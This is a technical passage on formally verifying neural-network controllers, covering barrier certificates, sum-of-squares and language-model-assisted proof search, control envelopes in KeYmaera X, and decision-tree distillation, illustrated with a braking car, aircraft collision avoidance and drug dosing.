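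This reply works only as far as the check can be trusted. Checking a 512-unit certificate takes thousands of patches and a large program, so instead of the weights, the reviewer must trust the verifier and the file that encodes the plant, the initial states and the unsafe states. That is still an improvement, because many people can test one verifier on many problems, while each controller is new. Some verifiers also produce a proof that a smaller program can recheck.

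The reviewer gets a fixed claim and a yes or no, or else a specific state where the certificate fails. She can also plot the certificate. For the car, one plot of the boundary against the parabola shows everything, including the 10 m of extra distance that the network requires at 20 m/s. The plot would also reveal a mistake in the encoding. If someone had entered the unsafe states as p < −5 instead of p < 0, a verifier could correctly return "yes" for a certificate that lets the car drive through the obstacle, but the plot would show the safe set extending past the obstacle. With six state variables, each plot shows two and holds the other four fixed, so the plots can miss errors at other values of those four.

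Replacing the parabola with a trained network loses the explanation. The value of p − v²/10 is a margin in metres, but a trained network's output has no fixed unit. Multiplying it by seven leaves all three conditions intact, so only its sign has a definite meaning. The brake limit is also no longer visible. On a wet road with b = 3, the four-unit certificate fails, because at 20 m/s on its boundary h' = 12 − 20 = −8. A reviewer who has the parabola can replace v²/10 with v²/6 and immediately see which starting states are no longer safe. With a trained network, the developer has to train and verify again, and the weights don't show which of them depended on the brakes.

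## Certificates written as short formulas

A person derived the parabola p − v²/10 by reasoning about an emergency stop. For other plants, programs can search for a formula of this kind. The established method, sum-of-squares programming, solves an optimisation problem over polynomials. More recently, researchers have had language models write candidate formulas, which a solver or a proof assistant then checks.

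### Sums of squares

A square is never negative, so a polynomial that equals a sum of squares is never negative. Readers can check the equality by multiplying out the squares and comparing coefficients.

The first barrier condition for the car requires h = p − v²/10 to be non-negative at every initial state. At those states p − 50 ≥ 0 and v(20 − v) ≥ 0. A sum-of-squares program looks for a multiplier for each of these two expressions. The multipliers must be sums of squares themselves, and a non-negative constant is the simplest case. Whatever remains of h after subtracting the multiplied expressions must also be a sum of squares. One solution is

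p − v²/10 = (p − 50) + 0.2·v(20 − v) + 0.1·(20 − v)² + 10.

No term on the right is negative at an initial state, so the identity proves the condition.

With the multipliers 1 and 0.2, the remainder is 0.1v² − 4v + 50. To write it as a sum of squares, the program arranges its coefficients in a Gram matrix, with a row and a column each for 1 and v. The diagonal entries are 50 and 0.1, and the other two are each −2, half of the coefficient −4. A polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when it has a Gram matrix that is positive semidefinite. For a two-by-two matrix, this means the diagonal entries and the determinant are non-negative, and here the determinant is 50 × 0.1 − 2² = 1. Averaging two valid matrices gives another valid one, so the search is a convex program and the solver can't get stuck at a poor local solution.

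The boundary condition is harder if h is unknown too. The usual approach is to require that h' − λh be non-negative, where λ is any polynomial, because this expression equals h' wherever h = 0. But then the program has to find λ and h together, and their product makes the problem non-convex. Ren and Zhao (2026) note in *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* that such problems are NP-hard. Fixing λ in advance makes the program convex again, but it may exclude every valid barrier.

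The program also grows quickly, because a Gram matrix needs a row for every product of variables up to half the polynomial's degree. The table gives the number of separate entries in one matrix, and each barrier condition needs at least one such matrix.

| State variables | Degree 4 | Degree 6 | Degree 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 55 | 120 |
| 6 | 406 | 3,570 | 22,155 |
| 12 | 4,186 | 103,740 | 1,657,110 |

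A failed search is inconclusive, since some polynomials, such as x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1, are never negative and yet are not sums of squares. The multipliers help. A theorem by Putinar, which Ren and Zhao use, guarantees that a polynomial that is strictly positive on a suitably described bounded set has a decomposition like the one for the car, but the multipliers may need a very high degree.

### How rounding can spoil a proof

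Solvers compute with rounded numbers, so their matrices satisfy the required identity only approximately. This matters little for the car because the determinant is 1, so an engineer can round the solver's entries to simple fractions and confirm the result in exact arithmetic.

Suppose instead that the initial states start at 40 m, where a car at 20 m/s has no margin. The remainder is then 0.1v² − 4v + 40 = 0.1(20 − v)², and its determinant is zero. The only multiplier of v(20 − v) that works is 0.2, which binary arithmetic cannot represent exactly. If the solver returns 39.999999 instead of 40, the polynomial is slightly negative at 20 m/s and the proof fails. Developers therefore require a small positive margin in each condition, which excludes valid certificates that have no slack.

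In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) took seven polynomial stability certificates that a numerical sum-of-squares check had accepted and rechecked them under strict conditions. Four failed. The numerical check had not proved those four, though they could still be valid.

An exact identity can also mislead if it leaves out a condition that the theorem requires. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Ducard and Onder, 2025) gives the example of an unstable system whose state x doubles at every step. For x between −½ and ½, an exact sum of squares proves that the function V = (x² − 4)²/5 decreases by at least x² at each step. But V has a peak at the target, x = 0, so it decreases because the state is moving away from the target. A Lyapunov function has to be lowest there. The paper describes further checks that rule out such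 solutions.

### Putting the network into the program

Detailleur and colleagues start from a given neural controller, which is unusual among the methods in this section. They use the fact that y = max(0, s) holds exactly when

y ≥ 0, y − s ≥ 0 and y(y − s) = 0.

The inequalities make y at least as large as both 0 and s, and the equation makes it equal to one of them. All three are polynomial, so a sum-of-squares program can represent a ReLU network exactly by treating each unit's output as an extra variable. The plant's equations must also be polynomial. Detailleur and colleagues use this method to prove stability, but the same encoding would also work for the barrier conditions.

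The obstacle is the size of the problem. The ARCH-COMP cruise controller has 100 hidden units and its plant has six state variables, for a total of 106 variables. Even at degree 4, a full Gram matrix would have about 17 million distinct entries. The certificate may also be long, because it may contain the outputs of the network's units as variables. A reviewer would then need the network's weights to evaluate it.

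### Language models that propose barriers

Guessing h first removes the problem with the product of λ and h, because only λ and the multipliers are still unknown. Ren and Zhao trained a small language model to make the guess. They generated 100,000 training systems by picking a random polynomial barrier and then constructing equations of motion that satisfy it. The model found barriers that passed the convex check for 61% of 1,000 test systems, compared with 36% for a solver that searched for λ and h together. The test systems came from the same generator as the training data, so the success rate on real plants could be quite different.

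General-purpose language models can also propose barriers without special training. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025), in *BarrierBench*, built a set of 100 systems with one to eight state variables and a program that runs the guess-and-check loop on them:

1. The program looks up a similar system that it has already solved and shows it to the language model as an example.
2. The model writes a barrier as a formula. For the 68 systems with control inputs, it also writes a controller as a formula.
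3. The program tests the barrier conditions at 5,000 sampled states and discards the candidate if any of them fails.
4. An SMT solver checks the conditions over the whole range of states.
5. Otherwise the program returns the violated conditions and the counterexamples to the model. The model first adjusts the coefficients and, if that doesn't work, changes the terms.

With Claude Sonnet 4, the loop solved 90 systems, compared with 41 for a single prompt. With ChatGPT-4o, the numbers were 46 and 17.

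Many of the systems are easy, though. In one, the next values of x₁ and x₂ are x₁ + 0.01(−100x₁ − x₂) and x₂ + 0.01(x₁ − 100x₂). These simplify to −0.01x₂ and 0.01x₁, so every step brings the state a hundred times closer to the origin. The model's barrier is a circle around the origin, and almost any circle that separates the initial states from the unsafe ones would work. For their own benchmark, Cao and colleagues kept only 32 of the 100 systems. They dropped 54 because the dynamics were too simple, for example because the controller could cancel every nonlinear term.

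Some of the proofs in BarrierBench apply only to an approximation of the system. Some solvers cannot handle sines and cosines, so the program sometimes replaces them with polynomials.

### LLM2Cert

LLM2Cert closes this gap with Lean, a proof assistant. A person or a language model writes the proof in a formal language, and Lean's small kernel checks it.

The language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, proposes a certificate and, where needed, a controller. The program derives the conditions and tests them on samples. It then sends each condition either to SMT solvers, with a 30-second limit, or directly to Lean. If the solvers time out or return an answer that holds only within a tolerance, the condition goes to Lean too. There the model writes a proof, reads the error messages and tries again, up to six times, but it can't change the statement it has to prove. After a confirmed counterexample, the model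 proposes a new candidate, with at most five candidates per system.

LLM2Cert verified 81 of 105 systems, of which 45 were safety problems, 7 were invariant-set problems and 29 were stability problems. A single proposal without feedback was enough for 63. To measure Lean's contribution, Cao and colleagues gave the 81 certificates to SMT solvers alone, with 15 minutes for each condition. The solvers verified 59. The other 22, which Lean helped to prove, all involved functions such as sines or exponentials. Extra time barely helped the solvers, which verified 58 of the 59 within 30 seconds per condition.

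### A proof to check by hand

Cao and colleagues illustrate the process with a system from BarrierBench, to which they added limits on the controls. BarrierBench's solvers had handled its cosine by approximation. The equations are

x₁' = x₂ + u₀,
x₂' = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₁.

The system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must stay out of the disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). Both controls must lie between −1 and 1. The language model proposed

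h = 1 − x₁² − x₂², u₀ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²), u₁ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²).

The safe set is the disc of radius 1 around the origin, and the controls push the state towards its centre. There are four conditions.

1. The controls stay within their limits. Since (1 − |x|)² ≥ 0, we have 1 + x² ≥ 2|x|, so neither control ever exceeds ½ in size.
2. h ≥ 0 at the initial states. There x₁² + x₂² ≤ 0.36, so h ≥ 0.64.
3. h < 0 at the unsafe states. The point (2, 2) is about 2.83 from the origin, so every unsafe state is at least 1.82 from it, and h is below −2.3.
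4. h' > 0 wherever h = 0, which is on the circle x₁² + x₂² = 1.

SMT solvers proved the first three conditions. For the fourth, Z3 and Yices could not handle the cosine, dReal needed bounds on the variables that the problem did not state, and cvc5 timed out. A person could have supplied the bounds, since every point on the circle has coordinates between −1 and 1. The model then tried to prove the condition in Lean. Its first two proofs failed because of a wrong lemma name and a misapplied lemma, but the third passed.

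To follow the proof, start from h' = −2x₁x₁' − 2x₂x₂'. Substituting the equations and the controls and collecting terms gives

h' = 2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + q·x₁x₂ + 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂²,

where q = −1.4 + 0.2x₁². On the circle, each part has a simple bound:

- x₁² and x₂² are at most 1, so the denominators are at most 2. The first two terms are therefore at least x₁² and x₂², which add up to 1.
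- q lies between −1.4 and −1.2. Since (|x₁| − |x₂|)² ≥ 0, the product x₁x₂ is at most ½ in size. The third term is therefore at least −0.7.
- A cosine is never below −1, so the last term is not negative.

Together they give h' ≥ 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

A reviewer can use this margin to find how large a disturbance the proof allows. If a disturbance adds a vector of length d to the state's velocity, it can lower h' by at most 2d on the unit circle, so the proof still holds for any d below 0.15.

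### Choosing the terms before the coefficients

The language models in BarrierBench and LLM2Cert have to get both the shape of the formula and its numbers right. *SLyM* (Fu, Li and You, 2026) uses a form of symbolic regression, a search for both the terms of a formula and their coefficients. Its language model proposes only the terms, and a convex program computes the coefficients.

For the braking car, a model might propose the terms p and v. The program would then look for a c that makes h = p − c·v a barrier. At the worst start, h ≥ 0 requires c ≤ 2.5. Full braking changes h at the rate 5c − v, so at 20 m/s the boundary condition requires c ≥ 4, and no c satisfies both. With p and v² instead, the conditions become c ≤ 0.125 and c ≥ 0.1, so any c in that range gives a valid barrier. Each condition is linear in c, so fitting c is easy once the terms are right.

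SLyM searches for Lyapunov functions, not barriers. Its model proposes 50 sets of up to ten terms, and the program fits the coefficients at up to 2,000 sampled states. If none of the results is acceptable, the program adds, removes or swaps one term at a time. Fu and colleagues also trained the model further on the sets of terms found this way, so it learns from failures through training instead of through counterexamples in a prompt.

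The split makes a large difference. On 600 generated systems, a model trained to write complete functions succeeded on 153, and one trained to write only the terms succeeded on 297. The full method succeeded on 326 of them and on 92 of 109 examples from the control literature. Acceptance combines formal checks with numerical tests, so a success is not necessarily a proof.

### What this means for a neural controller

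None of the language-model projects is designed to certify an existing neural controller. The systems studied by Ren and Zhao and in SLyM have no controller. In BarrierBench and LLM2Cert, the language model usually writes the controller together with the barrier, so it can choose a controller that makes the proof easy. One pendulum in LLM2Cert's benchmark comes with a controller, but it is a single tanh unit, a formula short enough to print. A reviewer can therefore learn little from the success rates about the chances of finding a short barrier for a network with thousands of weights.

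A formula found this way can also help certify a black-box controller. In the worked example, let r = −(x₁u₀ + x₂u₁) be the strength with which the controls push the state towards the centre. The bounds above give h' ≥ 2r − 0.7 on the circle for any controller, so a neural controller is safe if r > 0.35 at every point of the circle. The formula controller always achieves at least 0.5. A verifier only has to bound the network's two outputs along one curve, and the reviewer doesn't have to trust a second network because the certificate is a formula.

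If the network fails this check, a filter can correct its actions near the circle. The control limits allow an inward push of at least 1 everywhere on the circle, which is more than enough. A safe network that takes a wider route around the unsafe disc would also fail the check.

### What makes a formula readable

A formula that fits on one line can still be hard to interpret. For a plant with three state variables, Ren and Zhao's model produced a barrier with ten terms, including −1.116x₁x₃ and 2.008x₂x₃. A solver confirmed it, but a reviewer reading the coefficients could not easily tell which states the barrier rules out or notice a wrong sign.

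Certificates with fewer terms are easier to understand. For a system that behaves like a damped spring, SLyM found the certificate x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂². An earlier publication used an eight-term polynomial with coefficients such as 0.45219. According to Fu and colleagues, both work on the same disc around the origin. The shorter one can be checked with a page of algebra, and its level curves are ellipses, which are easy to sketch.

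Units also help reviewers check a formula. In p − v²/10, the 10 is twice the braking limit, so v²/10 is a distance in metres, like p. If someone typed v/10 by mistake, the units would no longer match, and a reviewer could spot the error without knowing anything about the controller. The barrier 1 − x₁² − x₂² fails this check if x₁ is a position and x₂ a speed, because it adds squares of different quantities. It can be read as a circle, but its value has no physical meaning.

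The most useful formulas also show where their numbers come from. Taheri and colleagues instruct the language model to write barriers with numbers only, which for the car would give p − v²/10 instead of p − v²/(2b). Unless reviewers recognise the 10 as 2b, it is as unexplained to them as a network weight, and they won't know what to change for a wet road.

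## Control envelopes proved in a theorem prover

A reviewer can see the brake limit in the formula p − v²/(2b), but still has to find out whether the network stays within it. With a control envelope, people first prove that a rule for the allowed actions keeps the system safe for unlimited time, and a program then checks that the network's actions satisfy the rule. The rule and its proof stay short however large the network is, and only the check has to run again after retraining.

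### A rule for a car that decides every half second

Suppose the braking car's controller chooses an acceleration and holds it for up to T seconds. The rule always permits full braking. It permits accelerating at A only if

p ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b).

The first two terms are the distance the car covers in T seconds. Its speed is then v + AT, and the last term is the distance it needs to stop from that speed. The condition therefore holds exactly when the car can accelerate now, brake fully from the next decision on, and still stop in time.

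With v = 20, A = 2, T = 0.5 and b = 5, the three terms are 10, 0.25 and 44.1, and add up to 54.35 m, so the car may accelerate at 60 m but not at 50 m. If it accelerates at 60 m, half a second later it is 49.75 m away and moving at 21 m/s. Coasting would now require 54.6 m, so the car has to brake at about 2.2 m/s² or more.

A network can output any acceleration a between −b and A. Putting a in place of A gives the right condition if the car is still moving at the end of the step, but not if it stops sooner. A car at 1 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² stops after 12.5 cm, but the formula requires only 10 cm, because under it the car would roll backwards for the rest of the half second. The correct condition in these cases is p ≥ v²/(−2a). Mistakes of this size are hard to spot by reading, so it is a good idea to have a machine check the proof.

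### The car as a program

Differential dynamic logic, or dL, is a language for stating and proving such claims. It describes a system as a small program that mixes software steps with physical motion. For constants b, A and T above zero, the claim about the car (with only the choice between braking fully and accelerating at A) is

```
v ≥ 0 and p ≥ v²/(2b)  →
[ ( ( a := −b  ∪  ( a := A; ?p ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b) ) );
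    t := 0;
    { p' = −v, v' = a, t' = 1  &  v ≥ 0 and t ≤ T }
  )* ]  p ≥ 0
```

The sign := sets a variable, and ∪ means the program may take either branch. A question mark is a test, and a run that fails it does not count. The car moves according to the equations in curly brackets for any length of time, as long as the condition after & stays true. The star repeats everything any number of times. The square brackets mean that p ≥ 0 holds after every possible run.

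The proof is an induction over the rounds of the loop. Its invariant is p ≥ v²/(2b), the region above the braking parabola.

1. The invariant holds at the start, by assumption.
2. It implies p ≥ 0, since v²/(2b) is never negative.
3. Each round preserves it. Under full braking, the margin p − v²/(2b) stays constant. If the car accelerates, the test guarantees enough room for T seconds of acceleration, and a shorter time needs less room.

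A run can end in the middle of a step, so the guarantee also covers the moments between decisions. It covers a controller that reacts at irregular intervals too, as long as no interval is longer than T.

KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for dL. The user applies proof rules, often through short scripts, until only statements about polynomials remain. External software such as the Wolfram Engine then checks whether these hold for all real numbers, using an algorithm called quantifier elimination. Because the proof keeps b, A and T as symbols, it covers every car. On the wet road, where b = 3, the distance a car travelling at 20 m/s needs in order to accelerate rises from 54.35 m to 83.75 m.

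A reviewer should also check that the rule always leaves some action available. If someone mistypes the tests so that no action ever passes, the program has no runs, and a claim about all of its runs is trivially true. The car's rule avoids this problem because full braking needs no test.

### From the proof to a monitor

The proof is about a program in dL, while the real controller is a network or some other code. ModelPlex, a method built into KeYmaera X, connects the two. It applies dL's proof rules to the controller part of the program and derives a formula about the values before and after one decision. In the usual notation, a plus sign marks the values afterwards. For the car with any acceleration, the formula is roughly

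p⁺ = p, v⁺ = v, and either a⁺ = −b, or −b ≤ a⁺ ≤ A and p satisfies the distance rule for a⁺.

If a decision satisfies this monitor formula, the proved envelope allows it. The first two conditions rule out software that overwrites its own distance reading.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, describe three uses for such a formula. A supervising program can test each action as the system runs and replace the ones that fail. It can also test the network's actions in order of preference and take the first that passes. Finally, a proof in advance that the network never violates the formula allows it to run without a supervisor.

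### Checking the network

VerSAILLE, by Teuber and colleagues, is a method for the third use. It starts from a proof, with an invariant I and a monitor M, that an envelope keeps the plant safe for unlimited time. It then searches for an input that lies in I and for which the network's action violates M. If a sound verifier shows that no such input exists, then by their theorem the plant is also safe for unlimited time when the network replaces the envelope.

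The argument is again by induction. The system starts in the invariant. Inside the invariant, the network can take only actions that the envelope allows, and the proof shows that those actions keep the system there. The network's behavior outside the invariant therefore doesn't matter. The verifier never has to compute how the car moves, so it avoids the errors that inflate reachable sets.

The two-unit braking network passes this check with half-second steps. The barrier function calculation showed that it brakes fully whenever its margin is at most 0.5v, and since it never accelerates, no step can reduce the margin by more than 0.5v. The five-unit network fails because at 50 m and 19.5 m/s, well inside the invariant, it accelerates at 1.5 m/s², and the rule requires 50.94 m for that acceleration.

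### What completeness adds

The theorem needs only a sound verifier, but a verifier that is merely sound often returns "unknown". Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions in a fixed format, and the car's rule contains v². Teuber and colleagues therefore wrote Mosaic, an algorithm that encloses the curves between straight pieces and passes the resulting linear queries to an existing verifier.

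Straight-line approximations can create false alarms. Suppose that a single line, 2v, replaces the stopping distance v²/10 for speeds up to 20 m/s. A car coasting at 10 m/s with 20 m to go then seems to break the rule, because the approximate condition requires 25 m, although the exact condition requires only 15 m. For each such case, Mosaic finds the surrounding region where the ReLU network is linear and the network's formula there, then uses an SMT solver to check whether the exact rule fails anywhere in that region. The solver's problem contains the few input variables but none of the network's units.

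For ReLU networks and polynomial rules, Mosaic reports "unsafe" if and only if a real violation exists. It can also list every region that contains a violation, which helps developers retrain the network or write a fallback for those states.

The other difficulty is the number of cases. The rules for aircraft contain up to 112 separate comparisons joined by "and" and "or". A simple expansion could produce 39 trillion verifier queries, whereas Mosaic produces about 19,000.

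### Aircraft collision avoidance

The main test, in 2024, used research networks for ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the FAA was developing to advise pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. There is one network for each previous advisory, and each network has six hidden layers of 45 units and chooses among nine advisories. Jeannin and colleagues had already proved an envelope for this problem in dL, so Teuber and colleagues could reuse both the rule and its invariant.

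They examined every situation in which the other aircraft flies level, the height difference is at most 8,000 ft, and the aircraft are 6 to 40 seconds from a near collision.

| Previous advisory | Result | Hours | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | none |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | none |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
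| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

The long times in the unsafe cases are for finding the complete list of counterexamples. The first appeared after 2 to 83 minutes. In one counterexample, the network advises the pilot to climb, then reverses to a descent of at least 1,500 ft/min. This leads to a near collision six seconds later that a different advisory would have avoided.

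One of the two proofs, for the "do not climb" network, needed a complete method. The linear approximation produced counterexamples, and only the exact check showed that they were all false alarms.

The two "safe" results leave out the advisory "clear of conflict", as the earlier envelope did, and assume that the other aircraft stays level. When Teuber and colleagues let that aircraft climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples for these two networks as well.

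### A car on the highway

Prebet and colleagues applied the method to a public challenge in which a neural network drives a car on a highway and must not hit neighbouring cars. Their model has one lane and one other car, which may accelerate and brake arbitrarily within its limits. The network's car may react at irregular intervals of up to T seconds. Its brakes may vary in strength, and the proof relies only on the weakest braking that the specification guarantees.

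The rule compares where the two cars would stop. Suppose both drive at 20 m/s, the car in front can brake at 5 m/s², and the network's car can be relied on to brake at only 3 m/s². The car in front needs 40 m to stop and the network's car about 67 m, so the gap must exceed 27 m plus a car's length. To permit any action other than braking, the rule adds a correction for the time T until the next decision. If the car is still moving at the next decision, the correction is (1 + a/b)(vT + aT²/2), the same loss of margin per step as for the braking car. The proof for driving behind another car has about 21,000 steps, and KeYmaera X checked it in about 15 seconds.

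The network chooses among three actions: brake, keep speed and accelerate. After training in the challenge's simulator, the first network had 14,917 regions where it broke the rule. Breaking the rule does not always cause a crash, since the worst case may not occur. Prebet and colleagues therefore simulated one run from each region. They found 538 crashes in ordinary simulated traffic, all of which braking would have prevented, and 3,593 when the car in front made an emergency stop.

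They then trained a smaller network with two layers of 16 units. They started most training runs inside the invariant and made other cars brake hard much more often. This network had no crashes in 1,000 test runs with a braking car in front. The verifier still found 11,059 bad regions, and simulations started from those regions produced 8,713 crashes behind a braking car. As with the airship, random test runs had almost never reached the bad regions.

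Neither network got a certificate, but the monitor was still useful. In 1,000 runs behind a braking car, the first network crashed 996 times on its own and never crashed when a supervising program enforced the monitor formula.

The most awkward finding was that the challenge's simulator did not match its written specification. In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car. In the simulator's default settings, it lowers a target speed by 5 m/s, and a separate controller adjusts the car's speed towards that target. A car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s responds to "brake" by accelerating to 15 m/s. A proof about the specification does not apply to networks trained with these settings, so Prebet and colleagues trained their own. The simulator also gave the car its full braking power every time, although the specification allows weaker braking. In 40 of the 8,713 crashes,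 even an emergency stop failed, which the proof rules out. Those crashes disappeared when the simulator took smaller time steps.

*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) measures how well a model fits the path-following controller in Autoware, an open-source self-driving system. The controller is conventional code, not a neural network. Ishii adapted an existing envelope for ground robots, proved it again in KeYmaera X, and compared its conditions with recordings from two simulators. The simulated cars reached their target points to within about 0.2–0.4 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed. The comparison covers only the recorded drives, so it supports the model but doesn't prove that Autoware always obeys it.

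### Joining the two proofs

In VerSAILLE, KeYmaera X checks the envelope, a separate verifier checks the network, and a theorem proved on paper joins the results. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, point out that no machine checks that a safety rule means the same thing in both tools. Their language, Vehicle, lets an engineer write the rule once, then translates it into queries for a network verifier and definitions for any of four general-purpose theorem provers (Rocq, Isabelle/HOL, Agda and Imandra).

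Their first example is a car in a crosswind. The wind can change by at most 1 unit per step, and the sensor that measures the car's distance from the middle of the road is off by at most 0.25. If r is the current reading, r₀ the previous one and c the network's change to the car's sideways velocity, the rule is

|c + 2r − r₀| < 1.25 whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25.

A car that was at y₀ and is now at y will next be at 2y − y₀ if its velocity doesn't change. The network adds c to this position, and the wind shifts it by at most 1. The readings r₀ and r differ from the true positions by at most 0.25 each, so 2r − r₀ differs from 2y − y₀ by at most 0.75. The rule keeps 2r − r₀ + c between −1.25 and 1.25, so the next position is less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 units from the middle. The next reading is then less than 3.25 units from the middle, so the rule applies again, and the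 car never gets further than 3 units from the middle.

*Vancomycert* uses Vehicle and Rocq for a network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that damages the kidneys if its concentration gets too high. The network may give a dose only if the current concentration plus the most that the dose could add stays within the limit. Doses are far enough apart for each to pass its peak before the next one, so the contribution of earlier doses can only fall. Induction over the doses then shows that the concentration stays within the limit for treatment of any length. With the constants in one published example, each unit of dose adds at most 0.0415 units of concentration, so at a concentration of 20 and a limit of 30, the largest permitted dose is about 241 units.

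Both rules are linear in the network's inputs and outputs, so an ordinary network verifier can check them. The nonlinear part, which for the drug involves exponentials, is handled in the theorem prover. The Rocq proof for the drug is about 1,200 lines long. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that this works only if a linear rule exists, and that the prover accepts the network verifier's answer without checking it. *Vancomycert* also proves nothing about whether the patient gets better. A network that gave almost none of the drug would satisfy the rule, and nobody has evaluated how well the trained network treats an infection.

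### Who supplies the rule

The method starts from a rule that someone has already proved safe. Engineers have developed such rules for cars and aircraft over decades. There may be no short rule that covers every safe way for a robot hand to turn a screwdriver, and without a rule the method cannot be used. The rule must also be a condition on the network's inputs, so "p ≥ v²/(2b)" does not qualify if the network takes camera images.

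Language models have begun to help with this step. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write proof scripts for KeYmaera X, which checked each attempt. They built five test problems that KeYmaera X's own automation could not solve. One of them, about cooling a nuclear plant, had taken a human expert three days. The program proved all five within a limit of eight runs and $24 of model use. When they gave the model the full record of failed attempts instead of a summary, it proved only two.

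They also had the program find the rules, and it succeeded on four of the five. In one problem, a forest department must keep predators and prey above minimum numbers, and it may release animals at unpredictable times. The program's rule is to release exactly enough animals to bring both populations to the level where they balance. Nothing changes after that, so the rule is safe for any length of time. The user still had to describe the kind of solution wanted. The rule also permits only one action in each state, which leaves a neural controller nothing to choose, and an envelope is useful for a network only if it permits the actions the network does well.

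Rules can also be computed numerically. Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates*, compute envelopes with fast reachability algorithms and then verify the result formally, since nobody has verified the reachability tools. They report that KeYmaera X's quantifier elimination cannot handle the sets needed for realistic systems. An envelope computed this way can cover plants for which nobody knows a formula, but it consists of many numbers describing a high-dimensional shape, so the reviewer loses the short symbolic rule that made envelopes attractive.

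## Replacing the network with a decision tree

Barrier functions and control envelopes give a reviewer a readable limit on what the controller may do, but the controller itself remains a network. Engineers can also replace the network with a controller that a person can read. The usual choice is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the state that ends in an action. For the braking car, a tree that decides every half second needs only three tests:

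```
Is the closing speed above 10 m/s?
  yes:  Is the obstacle more than 50 m away?   yes: coast    no: brake fully
  no:   Is the obstacle more than 15 m away?   yes: coast    no: brake fully
```

The tree's four end points, called leaves, each cover a box of states and assign the same action to all of them, so a reviewer can prove the tree safe one leaf at a time, using the margin p − v²/10. Full braking keeps the margin constant, so the braking leaves are safe. In a coasting leaf, the worst state is the corner with the shortest distance and the highest speed. Half a second of coasting leaves 40 m from a start of 50 m at 20 m/s, and 10 m from a start of 15 m at 10 m/s. Both are exactly the stopping distance, so the margin never turns negative.

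### Distillation

For harder plants, engineers often train a network first and then fit a tree that imitates it, a method called policy distillation.

1. Run the plant under the network, and record each state together with the network's action.
2. Fit a tree to these pairs. A standard algorithm finds the variable and threshold that best separate the different actions, splits the data there, and repeats on each part.
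3. Run the plant under the tree. Its mistakes lead to states that the network never visited, so record those states too, with the action that the network would have chosen there.
4. Add the new pairs to the old ones, fit a new tree and repeat. At the end, keep the tree that performs best.

Without the third step, the data would contain no examples of how to recover from the tree's own mistakes.

The best-known version is VIPER, from *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018). It samples states in proportion to how much reward the worst action there would lose. A car 41 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s will crash if it coasts for another half second, so VIPER samples this state often. At 90 m the same mistake does almost no harm. On the video game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes (tests and leaves together) for a perfect score, while the same loop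 without this weighting needed 7,967.

*Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) converts the network into an exactly equivalent decision tree instead of imitating it. For the two-unit braking network, let s = v − 0.4p. The tree has three leaves. The network coasts if s is at most −5, brakes at s + 5 if s is between −5 and 0, and brakes fully if s is positive. The tree for the faulty five-unit network would have further tests at 19.1, 19.5 and 19.9 m/s, and a reviewer could see the braking weaken between them. But the number of leaves grows with the number of on/off patterns of the network's units, so an exact tree for a large network may be enormous.

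### Fidelity and the remaining 1%

Fidelity is the share of states in a held-out sample for which the tree and the network choose the same action. Suppose a network behaves exactly like the four-leaf tree above, and a distilled copy differs from it only by coasting at speeds between 19.2 and 19.4 m/s. If the sample is spread evenly over speeds from 0 to 20 m/s, fidelity is at least 99%. But if the copy chooses an action every hundredth of a second, any car that starts above 19.2 m/s reaches this band and coasts into the obstacle. This happens for 4% of the starting speeds.

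A general bound shows how closely the tree must match the network for a safety proof to carry over. The two produce the same path until they first disagree. If they disagree on a share ε of the states along the way, the chance of any disagreement in H steps is at most Hε, so the network's accident probability can exceed the tree's by at most Hε. Farooq and Iqbal (2026) state this bound in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* and acknowledge that it is vacuous for their policies. With 200 steps and 2.1% disagreement, it comes to 4.2, while a probability cannot exceed 1. Guaranteeing a difference of at most one percentage point over 200 steps with this bound would take 99.995% agreement.

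High fidelity does not guarantee good performance either. Bastani and colleagues illustrate this with a row of squares, where the network walks left and steps down to a prize just before the end. A policy that always walks left agrees with the network on all but one square, yet misses the prize, while a policy that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere but collects another prize nearly as large. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, similarly found that in prediction tasks, some simple models that closely matched a network predicted worse than linear models trained directly on the data.

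The tree's fidelity to the network matters for safety only if the network stays in control. If the tree replaces the network, a proof about the tree applies to the controller, even where the tree disagrees with the old network.

### Checking a tree leaf by leaf

In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) verify trees by computing reachable sets. Before each step, their program cuts the current boxes at the tree's thresholds, so that each piece lies in a single leaf and has one known action. It then moves each piece forward under that action and drops any piece that lies inside another with the same action.

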